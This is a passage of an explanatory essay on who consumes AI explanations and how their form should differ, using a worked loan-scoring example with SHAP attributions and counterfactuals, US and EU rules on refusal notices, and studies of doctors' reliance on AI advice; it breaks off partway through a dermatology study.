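# Who uses machine explanations, and how the user should shape their form

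## What a consumer of an explanation is, and what can be varied for it

Explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to explain what AI systems do and why, is older than today's systems. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, engineers built expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to problems in medicine, engineering and geology. These programs could print the chain of rules behind a conclusion, but Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) report in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* that developers found the traces hard to interpret and subject experts did not recognise the reasoning in them. Models that learn from data, especially neural networks, have no such rules to print, so researchers devised methods that explain a model's output after it is produced.

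Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) observed in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that many explanation methods are developed without a stated user and end up making most sense to the people who build them. Users of explanations now include doctors, auditors, people refused loans, and programs that act on an explanation without human supervision.

### The terms

An explanation is information that someone or something offers to account for a system's output, behaviour or inner workings. This definition is deliberately broad and includes bad explanations. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US standards institute NIST, likewise counts any evidence, support or reasoning related to an output or a process, whether or not it is correct or intelligible. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) uses "interpretation"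 for the understanding that a recipient gains from an explanation. A designer controls the explanation but can't guarantee that the recipient will understand it as intended.

The explainer is the person, method or model that produces the explanation. The consumer is the person or system that uses it, for example to contest a decision, find a bug or choose a next action. NIST's report uses the term "intended consumer(s)"; other writers use "explainee", "recipient" or "audience".

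Content is the information in an explanation, such as which inputs mattered or what would have changed the result. Format is how that content is presented to the consumer, including its length, its order and whether it is prose, a chart, a list of numbers, a structured record with named fields or a formal proof. *“Explanation” is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how far content can vary for a single event with the example of a self-driving car that runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to know that it swerved to save a life, and a court wants the rules that determine who pays for the wall.

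### A refused loan, worked through

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this rule:

score = 300 + 2 × income − 3 × credit utilisation − 40 × missed payments

Income is in thousands a year. Credit utilisation is the percentage of available credit that the borrower is using. The lender approves anyone who scores 170 or more. The average applicant earns 60 thousand, uses 40% of the available credit and has missed 0.5 payments, which gives 300 + 120 − 120 − 20 = 280. One applicant earns 50 thousand, uses 80% and has missed two payments, which gives 300 + 100 − 240 − 80 = 80, so the lender refuses.

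Why 80? One kind of answer is a feature attribution, a number for each input that measures how much it moved the output. For a linear rule like this one, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the attribution as the input's weight times the distance between its value and the average value:

- Utilisation: −3 × (80 − 40) = −120
- Missed payments: −40 × (2 − 0.5) = −60
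- Income: 2 × (50 − 60) = −20

The three add up to −200, exactly the distance from the average score of 280 down to 80.

Most models are less obliging, because the effect of one input depends on the values of the others. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations), handles this with a device from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a team's winnings among its members. The inputs are the players. Write v(S) for the model's output when the inputs in the set S take the applicant's values and the rest stand at some background value. The attribution of input i, out of d inputs forming the set D, is then

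φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ D∖{i} of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The formula adds the inputs one at a time, measures how much the output changes when input i is added, and averages that change over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee proved that only this method satisfies three conditions: the attributions must add up to the output; an absent input must get zero; and if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, regardless of the other inputs, its attribution must not fall. For the loan score, the order makes no difference, and the attributions are −120, −60 and −20.

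Those numbers depend on two choices. The first is which output to explain. If SHAP explains the lender's yes-or-no decision instead of the score, with the average applicant as background, the attributions are quite different. The average values can be replaced with the applicant's in six orders. In all six, the approval turns into a refusal when utilisation changes, because income and missed payments together lower the score only to 200, which is not enough for a refusal. SHAP therefore attributes the refusal entirely to utilisation.

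The other choice is the background, or baseline. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) compare 24 algorithms in this family in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, and warn that the baseline heavily influences the result. If the baseline is an imaginary applicant with zeros everywhere, who would score 300, our applicant's attributions become utilisation −240, missed payments −80 and income +100. Income now counts in the applicant's favour instead of against them, though neither the rule nor the applicant has changed. Chen and colleagues consider the average a reasonable baseline for linear models, but note that it is odd for inputs that come in whole units. The average number of missed payments, for example, can be a fraction, which no real applicant could have.

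A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it for people subject to automated decisions, and their example gives the income that would have secured a refused loan. Our applicant is 90 points short. Each percentage point of utilisation lowers the score by 3 points, so reducing utilisation by 30 percentage points, to 50%, would bring the score to 300 + 100 − 150 − 80 = 170, which is just enough.

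An income of 95 thousand would also be enough. A clean payment record alone would not be, because it raises the score only to 160, but a clean record plus another 5 thousand of income raises it to 170. Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest change that gives the desired result, which philosophers call the "closest possible world". They admit that "smallest" needs a measure of distance and that the most useful counterfactual depends on what a person can change.

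The attributions and the counterfactual are both true of the same refusal, but they give different information. Missed payments rank second in the attributions but do not appear in the counterfactual. The approval mark of 170 determines the counterfactual but does not affect the attributions of the score.

### One content, four formats

Now hold the content still. Take the average score, the three attributions, the applicant's score and the approval mark. As a formula:

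280 − 120 (utilisation) − 60 (missed payments) − 20 (income) = 80 < 170

As a chart, at ten points to the character:

```
Average applicant   280  ████████████████████████████
Utilisation        -120                  ░░░░░░░░░░░░
Missed payments     -60            ░░░░░░
Income              -20          ░░
This applicant       80  ████████
Approval mark       170                  |
```

The explanation can be written as a sentence: "An average applicant scores 280; high credit utilisation takes off 120 points, missed payments 60 and income 20, which leaves this applicant at 80, below the 170 needed for approval."

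As a structured record:

```
{
  "decision": "refused",
  "score": 80,
  "approval_mark": 170,
  "average_score": 280,
  "contributions": {
    "utilisation": -120,
    "missed_payments": -60,
    "income": -20
  }
}
```

A person can quickly see from the chart that utilisation far outweighs income. A program would have to extract that from the chart's pixels, but it can read it from the record in one step. The sentence suits a letter, but it is also the format in which a number can most easily be left out unnoticed.

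In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) built this separation into a working system. For each prediction of diabetes or stroke risk, the system stores the SHAP values and the limits on what the text may claim in one fixed record. Three language-model components then turn the record into a text for a patient, a clinician or a data scientist. The first plans the order, tone and level of detail, the second writes the text, and the third checks the draft against the record.

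The check was necessary because one draft for a patient listed hypertension and gender among the reasons for a positive stroke prediction, although both had pushed the prediction the other way. Changing an explanation's format can therefore distort its content, and this happens easily in prose. Musicco and colleagues found that judges preferred their texts for patients and clinicians to those of all 11 comparison systems. For data scientists, judges preferred the texts of simpler systems that used a single prompt naming the audience. These results show which texts people and models prefer, but a preferred text does not necessarily lead to a better decision.

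### Faithfulness and simulatability

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the system computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Its example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. If the reasons given are plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rule based on reasoning the model did not use. In the loan case, "refused because of low income" is plausible but largely unfaithful, because income accounts for 20 of the 200 points, and raising it to the average would bring the score to 100.

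An explanation can be tidy and easy for a machine to read and still be wrong. *XABPs* (Fettke, Fournier and colleagues, 2025), a paper on business processes that run themselves, includes a sample record in which an AI agent explains a supplier's score of 4.05 out of 10. According to the record, adding the missing compliance would raise the score to 6.3. But in the agent's own instructions compliance makes up a quarter of the score, so raising it from 3 to a perfect 10 would add only 1.75, for a total of 5.8.

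Simulatability is how well a consumer who has the explanation can predict the system's behaviour. Researchers disagree about how it relates to faithfulness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) repeats the view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a human or a language model judge. *Self-CTRL* (2026) lets the predictor be a user or a piece of code. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, contrast faithfulness, which is how well the explanation fits the model, with simulatability, which is how useful the explanation is to its recipient.

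The loan example is a reason to keep them apart. The scoring rule is perfectly faithful, and anyone who can do arithmetic can predict every decision with it. (Lundberg and Lee remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.) The counterfactual is just as faithful but supports far fewer predictions. A consumer who knows that lowering utilisation to 50% is the smallest sufficient change can predict that this applicant would fail at 60%, but knows nothing about what a pay rise would do. The false rule "the lender refuses anyone above 50% utilisation" predicts correctly for every applicant with an income of 50 thousand and two missed payments. It fails for someone on 60 thousand with a clean record, whom the lender would accept at up to about 83%, but a consumer who saw only the first group would call it an excellent explanation.

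A reader can score well on a simulatability test by solving the task without using the explanation, and this problem matters more as language models replace human readers in such tests. Poché and colleagues asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, with and without explanations. The classifier had got half the test items wrong, so a language model that always gave the correct answer would score about 0.5. Given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, the language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets. They were solving the task themselves and making some of the same mistakes as the classifier, and the explanations changed their predictions only a little.

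Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_0" forces a model to rely on the explanation. It also created another shortcut, because a dummy explanation that only revealed which name belonged to which label beat every other concept-based explanation in the test. A simulatability score therefore needs to be compared with the same consumer's score without the explanation, and it may not carry over to another consumer. Three of the four language models showed small gains, while Llama-3.1-8B showed the reverse pattern.

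### Who the consumers are

Tomsett and colleagues list six roles, and later work most often builds on or disputes this list. Creators build or own the system. Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs. Executors make decisions with its help, and decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect. Data-subjects are the people whose personal data was used to train it. Examiners audit or investigate it.

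In their loan scenario, the lender, or a firm it hired, is the creator. Customer-facing staff are the operators, and the senior staff who set the lending policy are the executors. The applicant is the decision-subject, earlier applicants are data-subjects, and the regulator and the financial ombudsman are the examiners.

The scenario shows why we need separate terms for the consumer of an explanation and the person the decision affects. The refusal affects the applicant whether or not anyone explains it. The clerk who looks up "utilisation −120" before phoning the applicant is a consumer, even though the refusal does not affect the clerk. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction. It counts loan officers and doctors among the "users" and treats "affected parties" as a separate class, alongside developers,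 deployers and regulators.

One person can fill more than one role. A driver with a navigation app operates the system, makes the decision and sits in the resulting traffic. It can also be unclear who fills a role. Tomsett and colleagues, who proposed the division, report that they argued among themselves over whether the doctor or the patient is the executor when an AI system recommends a treatment.

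Machines have come into these lists slowly. NIST's report has no roster of roles, and it organises its principles around people on the ground that humans are the ones who consume explanations. Tomsett and colleagues expected humans to fill most of their roles but added that machines might increasingly do so. Fettke and colleagues put both on one list, which came out of a 2025 research seminar:

| Recipient | Use for the explanation | Suggested form |
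|---|---|---|
| End user, such as a loan customer | Understand a decision about themselves | Simple, outcome-focused language |
| Process participant, such as a loan verification clerk | Know what to do next and why | Step-by-step rationale, alerts |
| Process manager | Watch performance, react to anomalies | Dashboards, summaries, what-if analysis |
| Business analyst | Find bottlenecks, check the rules | Causal analysis, counterfactuals |
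| Compliance officer or auditor | Trace decisions, check legality | Audit trails, logs of rules applied |
| The system itself | Monitor, diagnose and reconfigure itself | Logs, symbolic reasoning, anomaly detection |
| Connected systems, such as customer databases | Keep data and processes in step | Structured events, data with defined meanings |
| AI agents | "Proactive, collaborative, interactive" | Internal reasoning, shared knowledge |

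The bottom row of the table shows how new the subject is. The table lists a need for a clerk or an auditor, but for AI agents it lists only three adjectives that describe the agent, not what it would do with an explanation. The human rows are not well supported either. Langer and colleagues collected more than 100 publications that claim explanations will satisfy some stakeholder's wish, such as trust, fairness or ease of debugging, and most of them assert the benefit without testing it.

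### What should fix the format: role, purpose or question

The lists suggest finding out which role the consumer has, then looking up the explanation that goes with it. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) comes close to providing a lookup table for this. It matches counterfactuals to operators, validators (auditors and compliance officers) and the people subject to a decision, and SHAP and similar methods to developers and validators. On this view, our refused applicant gets a plain sentence about 50% utilisation, and every other refused applicant gets the same sentence with the relevant number filled in. The lender's engineers and auditors get the −120, −60 and −20.

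Suresh and colleagues object that classifying users by role combines traits that vary separately. "Consumer of the model" covers both a doctor and a patient, who know very different things. An auditor may want the same input-by-input detail as an engineer without having the engineer's training. People also change within a role as they get used to a system, and nearly everyone shares some goals, such as checking for bias. The researchers instead describe users by what they know (from formal study, from using tools, from lived experience) and, separately, by what they want, from long-term goals to immediate tasks. They coded 58 papers this way and could describe the users in all of them. This supports the scheme as a vocabulary but does not show that explanations designed with it work better.

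*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) goes further and treats what the recipient, "human or artificial", will do with the explanation as more important than what kind of recipient it is. Wachter and colleagues had already named three purposes that a single refused applicant might have: to understand the decision, to contest it, or to get a different result next time.

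The purpose view predicts that the same loan applicant needs different explanations for different purposes. An applicant who plans to reapply needs the 50% figure. One who suspects that the two missed payments belong to somebody else needs to see that the lender counted them, which the sentence about utilisation does not mention. That applicant also needs the approval mark, because removing both payments from the file would give a score of 160 and the loan would still be refused. The purpose view also predicts that a budgeting program managing the applicant's debts in order to reapply needs the same 50% figure.

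A third camp starts from the question the user asks. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM using a bank of questions that users might ask about an AI system, sorted into nine categories. They also mapped explanation methods onto the categories. An attribution for a single prediction answers "Why?", and a counterfactual answers "How to be that?", or what it would take to get the other result. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes a design method on this basis, in which the designer collects users' questions before picking a technique.

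*Explanation for Whom?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues against tailoring explanations by audience. A developer and a regulator can study the same attribution plot and disagree about whether it explains anything, because they have different questions. The paper proposes a single record that answers several legitimate questions about the same decision, labels each answer, and leaves any divergence between them visible. In 2018, Preece and colleagues suggested a similar layered object that each recipient unpacks as needed, but they still assigned each layer to its main stakeholders.

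For the loan, such a record would list the attributions under "Why is the score below average?" and the 50% figure under "What would have led to approval?". It would also include a note that missed payments rank second in one answer and are absent from the other. The applicant, the clerk and the regulator would each receive this record and find their own question in it.

The three views differ most clearly when two consumers in different roles ask the same question. Suppose the applicant and an auditor both ask what would have turned this refusal into an approval. A strict role view allows them to receive different content, but the question view does not. The question view seems right in this case, because 50% utilisation would have been enough whoever asked. These frameworks rest mostly on scenarios, literature reviews and interviews, so the case for any of them relies more on argument than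 on measurement.

The consumer's question matters less for format. The applicant can use a sentence, while the budgeting program is better off with a named field, because they can read different things. What a consumer can read is part of the knowledge that Suresh and colleagues separated from role. Role still determines who may see what, which neither the question nor the consumer's knowledge can settle. Few lenders would give applicants the full scoring rule, even though it would answer every question in this section. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a lender may fear applicants who game a system they understand too well, and that a system's owner may want different levels of access for different roles.

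The user's purpose matters again when one question has several true answers. Correct answers to "What would have led to approval?" include 50% utilisation, an income of 95 thousand, and a clean payment record with 5 thousand more in income. An auditor checking how heavily the lender weighs income may want the second answer. An applicant who hopes to borrow next year can act on the first by paying down a credit card, but cannot go back and make the two payments on time, as the third would require.

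## A loan applicant who has been refused

A refused applicant has usually never used the system that scored them. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, call such people "prediction-recipients". Applicants can't rerun the model with different numbers. They get a letter, which they can use to correct an error in their data, contest the decision, or change something about their finances and reapply.

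### What each use requires

To correct an error, the applicant needs to know the values the lender used. Suppose the credit report in the loan example left out a rarely used card, and the applicant's true utilisation was 45% instead of 80%. The score should then have been 300 + 100 − 135 − 80 = 185, above the approval mark of 170. If the letter gives "credit utilisation" as a reason, the applicant at least knows where to look. If it also gives the 80% figure, the applicant can spot the mistake at once.

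Many people believe that their credit records contain mistakes. The law firm Goodwin Procter, in *Credit Reporting* (2026), reports that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received about 70,000 complaints about credit reporting in January 2023 and more than 460,000 in October 2025. The most common subject was inaccurate information on credit reports. A complaint is not a confirmed error, and the figures do not show how many of these people had just been refused a loan.

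An applicant who contests the decision also needs the list of factors the lender counted and the score needed for approval. If the applicant accepts every figure but objects to the rule, explanation methods are little help. As McDermid and colleagues point out, these methods describe how a model reached its output but do not give good reasons for it. An attribution shows that two missed payments lowered this applicant's score by 60 points relative to the average, but not that it is fair to deduct 40 points for each missed payment. The people who chose the training data and approved the model have to justify that deduction, so the letter should include a way to reach them.

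An applicant who wants to reapply needs to know what change they could realistically make that would be enough to get the loan approved, and roughly how long the lender will honor that standard.

### From attributions to a US notice

In the United States a refusal of credit is an "adverse action", and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires the lender to give specific reasons for it or to tell the applicant how to obtain them. Regulation B, which puts the Act into effect, requires the principal reasons. A lender cannot simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or fell short of its internal standards. The details are in the official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*. Our lender would go through these steps within 30 days of receiving a complete application:

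1. Choose a comparison group. The commentary describes two: all applicants, or those who scored at or slightly above the approval mark. Take all applicants first.
2. Work out the points that each factor adds or takes away, for this applicant and for the group's average.
3. Subtract. For a rule that only adds up points, the shortfalls match the applicant's SHAP values: 120 points on utilisation, 60 on missed payments and 20 on income. With a more complicated model, the lender would need SHAP or a similar method to get this far.
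4. Rank the shortfalls and drop any factor on which the applicant did better than the group.
5. Decide how many are "principal". The CFPB sets no number but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant, and it forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason. Utilisation and missed payments clearly qualify. Income, at 20 of the 200 points, is a matter of judgement.
6. Replace each factor with a phrase. Lenders commonly keep a list of standard phrases with a number for each, known as reason codes. The phrase must accurately describe a factor that the system scored.

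The letter might then read: "We are unable to approve your application. Principal reasons: proportion of available credit in use; missed payments."

The notice omits the sizes of the shortfalls, the comparison group and the approval mark. It can even omit whether a factor was too high or too low, because the CFPB does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. In the CFPB's example, a lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". If the notice lists utilisation, most people can guess that theirs was too high. If it lists "age of automobile", they may not know whether an older or a newer car would have helped. The commentary requires lenders to disclose that factor even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with credit.

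Many lenders do not rely on a score alone. If an applicant has a passing score but a loan officer refuses the loan after reading the file, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If the lender automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy, it must give the bankruptcy as a reason.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose it, along with up to four key factors that lowered it (five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them). This list does not replace the lender's own reasons, so an applicant can receive two lists, one explaining the credit score and the other explaining the lender's decision.

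### The two circulars on complex models

Some lenders use models from which they cannot easily extract reasons for a refusal. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular to the agencies that enforce the law, states that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons whatever technology they use, and must not use a model too complex for them to do so. A footnote adds that explanation methods applied after the fact only approximate the model. A lender that relies on them must therefore be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may not be possible for the least interpretable models.

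A second circular, from the CFPB (2023), concerned the Bureau's sample forms, which include a checklist of common reasons. A lender could not tick the nearest box if the real reason was something else. According to the law firm BH Law PLLC's summary of one example, if a model refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough.

Neither circular is in force. The Bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. It said that it now issues guidance only where this is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back enforcement. It also described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final". The CFPB's web page for *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023) now carries only the title and a note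 that the content has been archived.

The duty to give specific reasons still applies, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. Much of the 2022 circular's argument was quoted from these and from the commentary. The Bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, and the changes took effect on 21 July, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by the GAO, the congressional audit office. But the changes listed on the regulation's official page, the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, do not include any to adverse action notices.

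One of those changes does affect what an applicant can do with the reasons. The Bureau removed the "effects test", which covered practices that harm a protected group more than others, even without intent to discriminate, and stated that the Act does not recognise such claims. An applicant who learns that the model scored their profession, and believes that this excludes more women than men, can no longer rely on Regulation B unless the lender meant to discriminate.

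### What a European applicant can ask for

European law starts from what the person will do with the explanation. In the leading case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it supplied, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good.

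An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate. When CK tried to enforce that finding, a court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what the company had to disclose to her. The expert said this included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also called for a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's answer.

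The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took a different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), which interprets the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The CJEU held that this right is mainly meant to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. They are therefore entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must let them see which of their personal data the company used in the decision.

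Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step is concise and intelligible enough to pass this test. Complexity does not excuse the company from explaining. For a case like CK's, the CJEU suggested that a court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The judges did not make this form compulsory.

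Our lender's formula has three inputs and needs only school arithmetic, so the worry about complexity might not apply to it. But an applicant given only the formula would still have to look up the inputs, find the approval threshold and work out what follows. The lender can save the applicant this work by telling them that it used income, utilisation and missed payments, and that 50% utilisation would have led to approval.

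The expert's list was also meant to let CK verify the company's account, which the CJEU dealt with separately. A person can check their own data under the general right of access to it. If the company believes the rest of the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow Austria's rule, which normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

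Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right. If an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system, and the decision significantly affects a person, that person can ask the organisation for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. High-risk systems include those that score people's creditworthiness. The GDPR right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas Article 86 also covers decisions that a loan officer makes using a score. The Article 86 right applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

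It is not entirely clear whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. The obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July amendment, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, describes the postponement as covering Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on that reading it kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 and already applies. But the article that defines which systems are high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III, so a lender could argue that no credit-scoring system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. Until then, a refused applicant is safer relying on the GDPR.

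### Reason lists and counterfactuals

The US notice is a list of reasons, while the CJEU's suggestion resembles a counterfactual. They suit different uses:

| Use | Reason list | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Correct an error | Directs the applicant to the main factors, usually without the values | Can show the value used, but only for a factor it changes |
| Contest the decision | Names the main factors, including those nobody can change | Leaves out any factor it does not change |
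| Change something and reapply | Gives no target | Gives a target, which may be out of reach |

"With 50% utilisation instead of 80%, we would have approved you" exposes an error in the 80%, but not one in the missed payments.

Whether a counterfactual helps with reapplying depends on recourse, which is a person's ability to get a favourable decision by changing things within their control. Write x for the applicant's current values, a for a set of changes and f for the score. Finding recourse means solving

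minimise cost(a) subject to f(x + a) ≥ 170 and a ∈ A(x)

where A(x) is the set of changes that this applicant can make and cost(a) measures how hard they are. Without the restriction to A(x), the result is an ordinary counterfactual, which may require the impossible. If only utilisation can change, our applicant's answer is still 50%. If the applicant also expects a pay rise of 5 thousand, the condition becomes 300 + 110 − 3u − 80 ≥ 170, and a utilisation u of about 53% is enough.

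Some people have no realistic recourse. An applicant with an income of 20 thousand, 40% utilisation and six missed payments scores 300 + 40 − 120 − 240 = −20. Paying off every card would raise the score only to 100, and the applicant would still need an income of 55 thousand to be approved. The notice would list missed payments and income, and would look as usable as anyone else's.

An applicant can meet even an accurate target without reducing the debt. Someone who owes $8,000 on a credit limit of $10,000 can reach 50% by repaying $3,000, but also by opening cards with another $6,000 of credit and repaying nothing. The lender may also change the rule while the applicant saves. If the approval mark rises to 185, the applicant needs 45%. A counterfactual describes a past decision, so an applicant can rely on it for the next one only if the lender promises to honour it until a certain date.

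A short letter can combine the two formats:

> We used an income of $50,000, credit utilisation of 80% and two missed payments. Compared with our average applicant, utilisation lowered your score most, followed by missed payments. We would have approved this application if your utilisation had been 50% or less. If any of these figures is wrong, or you want a person to review the decision, you can call this number.

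Social science research that McDermid and colleagues review offers some support for the combination. It found that people prefer explanations that contrast one outcome with another and also give the underlying cause. As with the preferences for rewritten medical explanations, this does not show that people act more effectively on the explanations they prefer.

For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers. They showed each a mock-up of an AI system that recommended drug doses or course placements, and asked what they would do with the information. From the answers they compiled a catalogue that links 12 categories of information to 60 actions. Some actions involved the system, such as opening a patient's record, and others took place outside it, such as phoning a pharmacist.

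The catalogue also includes changes of mind. One doctor, asked what they would do if they knew which variables the model had used, struggled to think of an action and said they would trust the application more. A list of reasons could likewise make a refused applicant more willing to accept the decision without giving them any way to act on it. Participants also did not distinguish between an explanation and the rest of the interface, including a "contact us" button, and an applicant may need a phone number as much as the reasons.

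This evidence applies only partly to loan applicants. The participants were professionals making decisions about patients and students, and they described what they would do in an imagined case. Mansi and colleagues did not measure whether anyone understood an explanation correctly or got a better result from it. They do propose stating which action each piece of information should lead to and then observing whether people take it, a test that would suit refusal letters. Researchers could plant an error in a fictional credit file and count how many readers of each kind of letter dispute it, or how many choose a change that would get them approved. The legal standards do not rest on tests like these. The CFPB cites no experiment for its view that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and the CJEU cites none for its view that a counterfactual is intelligible.

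### Objections to the listed reasons

It makes more sense for a lender to list every reason for a refusal and indicate which ones the applicant can do something about than to list only the "actionable" ones. Critics can object that the reasons are often ones the applicant cannot change, such as past missed payments, or that change only with time, such as length of residence. Those reasons would be useless if the notice existed only to help people reapply, but the CFPB quoted two other purposes in its 2022 circular. A federal appeals court had reasoned that lenders who know they must explain their decisions will be discouraged from discriminating, and a Senate report had argued that applicants could get mistakes corrected. A factor that nobody can change may well be the one that most deserves a challenge, and leaving it out would hide it from the people with most reason to question it.

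The reasons also depend on the comparison group. Suppose applicants who only just pass have, on average, an income of 60 thousand, 70% utilisation and one missed payment, which gives 300 + 120 − 210 − 40 = 170. Compared with them, our applicant falls short by 40 points on missed payments, 30 on utilisation and 20 on income. Missed payments are now the first reason instead of the second, although the rule and the applicant are the same. The commentary allows either comparison. With three factors, only the order changes, but with hundreds of inputs, the two comparisons could produce largely different lists of four reasons.

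Both lists are true, since they answer different questions. One explains why the applicant scored below average, and the other explains what separated them from people who barely got the loan. The second is closer to what a refused applicant wants to know, and its shortfalls add up to exactly the 90 points the applicant was missing. A lender can name the comparison group in a few words, and should choose it before seeing any application so that it can't pick the more convenient list case by case. A counterfactual needs no comparison group, but it does need a measure of distance, and the choice of measure is just as debatable.

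The hardest objection to answer is that lenders write these letters and may prefer reasons that do not provoke complaints. The ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026), an advice column from the American Bankers Association, shows how this can happen. A bank had refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with a strong credit score and sufficient income. After considering guidance on immigration status, it doubted the income would continue. It asked whether to cite "insufficient income" or "immigration status".

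The column advised against both. The first was untrue, and the second was not the actual reason, which was that the bank could not determine that the income would continue. The column added that citing immigration status might make the applicant think the bank had acted unlawfully. It suggested wording such as "unable to determine continuation or stability of income".

The advice follows the rule on accuracy, and the column notes that banks use similar wording for people with temporary or seasonal jobs. But this applicant has a stable job and would not learn from the letter why the bank doubted the income. The withdrawn 2023 circular treated a similar case differently, considering a phrase about projected income too vague when the real cause was the person's profession. One could argue the same of a phrase about continuity when the doubt comes from immigration status. The column shows an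 adviser considering the applicant's likely reaction when choosing among descriptions of the same decision, though it does not show that lenders choose false reasons.

Counterfactuals give a lender the same freedom to choose among true explanations. "An income of 95 thousand would have been enough" and "50% utilisation would have been enough" are both true for our applicant, but the first is much more likely to make them give up.

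The rules limit this freedom to some extent. A US lender must disclose every principal reason and may cite only factors that it scored, so it cannot leave missed payments off the list just because people tend to dispute them. But the applicant sees only the finished letter. To catch a lender that breaks these rules, someone has to rerun the ranking on the real model, or the lender has to supply a technical proof that it ran the ranking honestly. In Europe, a data protection authority or court can demand the information that the applicant may not see. In the United States, the CFPB has announced that it will reduce its enforcement to what the law strictly requires, and it noted in the Federal Register that other federal and state regulators have overlapping powers.

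## Radiologists and other doctors who receive AI advice

A radiologist who receives a diagnosis from an AI system can check it against the scan, the patient's history and years of training, whereas a refused applicant can check a letter against little more than their own records. For each patient, the radiologist must decide whether to follow the system's advice or overrule it.

An explanation helps doctors if it makes them more likely to accept correct advice and less likely to accept wrong advice. If it makes them accept more of both, it has only made the system more persuasive. It should therefore include something the doctor can check independently, such as the position of a lesion or a blood result that would rule out the diagnosis. The best length and layout are harder to work out by argument alone, so researchers have run experiments.

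### Measuring over-reliance

Over-reliance means following a system's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Even specialists can over-rely badly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated about 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from about 80% to 20%.

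Researchers often measure over-reliance by counting how often doctors agree with wrong advice. This can overstate the system's influence, because a doctor and a program can make the same mistake independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who saw a wrong suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations. In a comparison group, where the software hid its suggestions, doctors still matched the wrong ones in 19 of 47. The difference was not statistically significant.

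One remedy is to have doctors commit to an answer before they see the advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 dermatology doctors and CORA, a language model system that looks up medical texts and cites them in its answers. Across 736 decisions, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answer.

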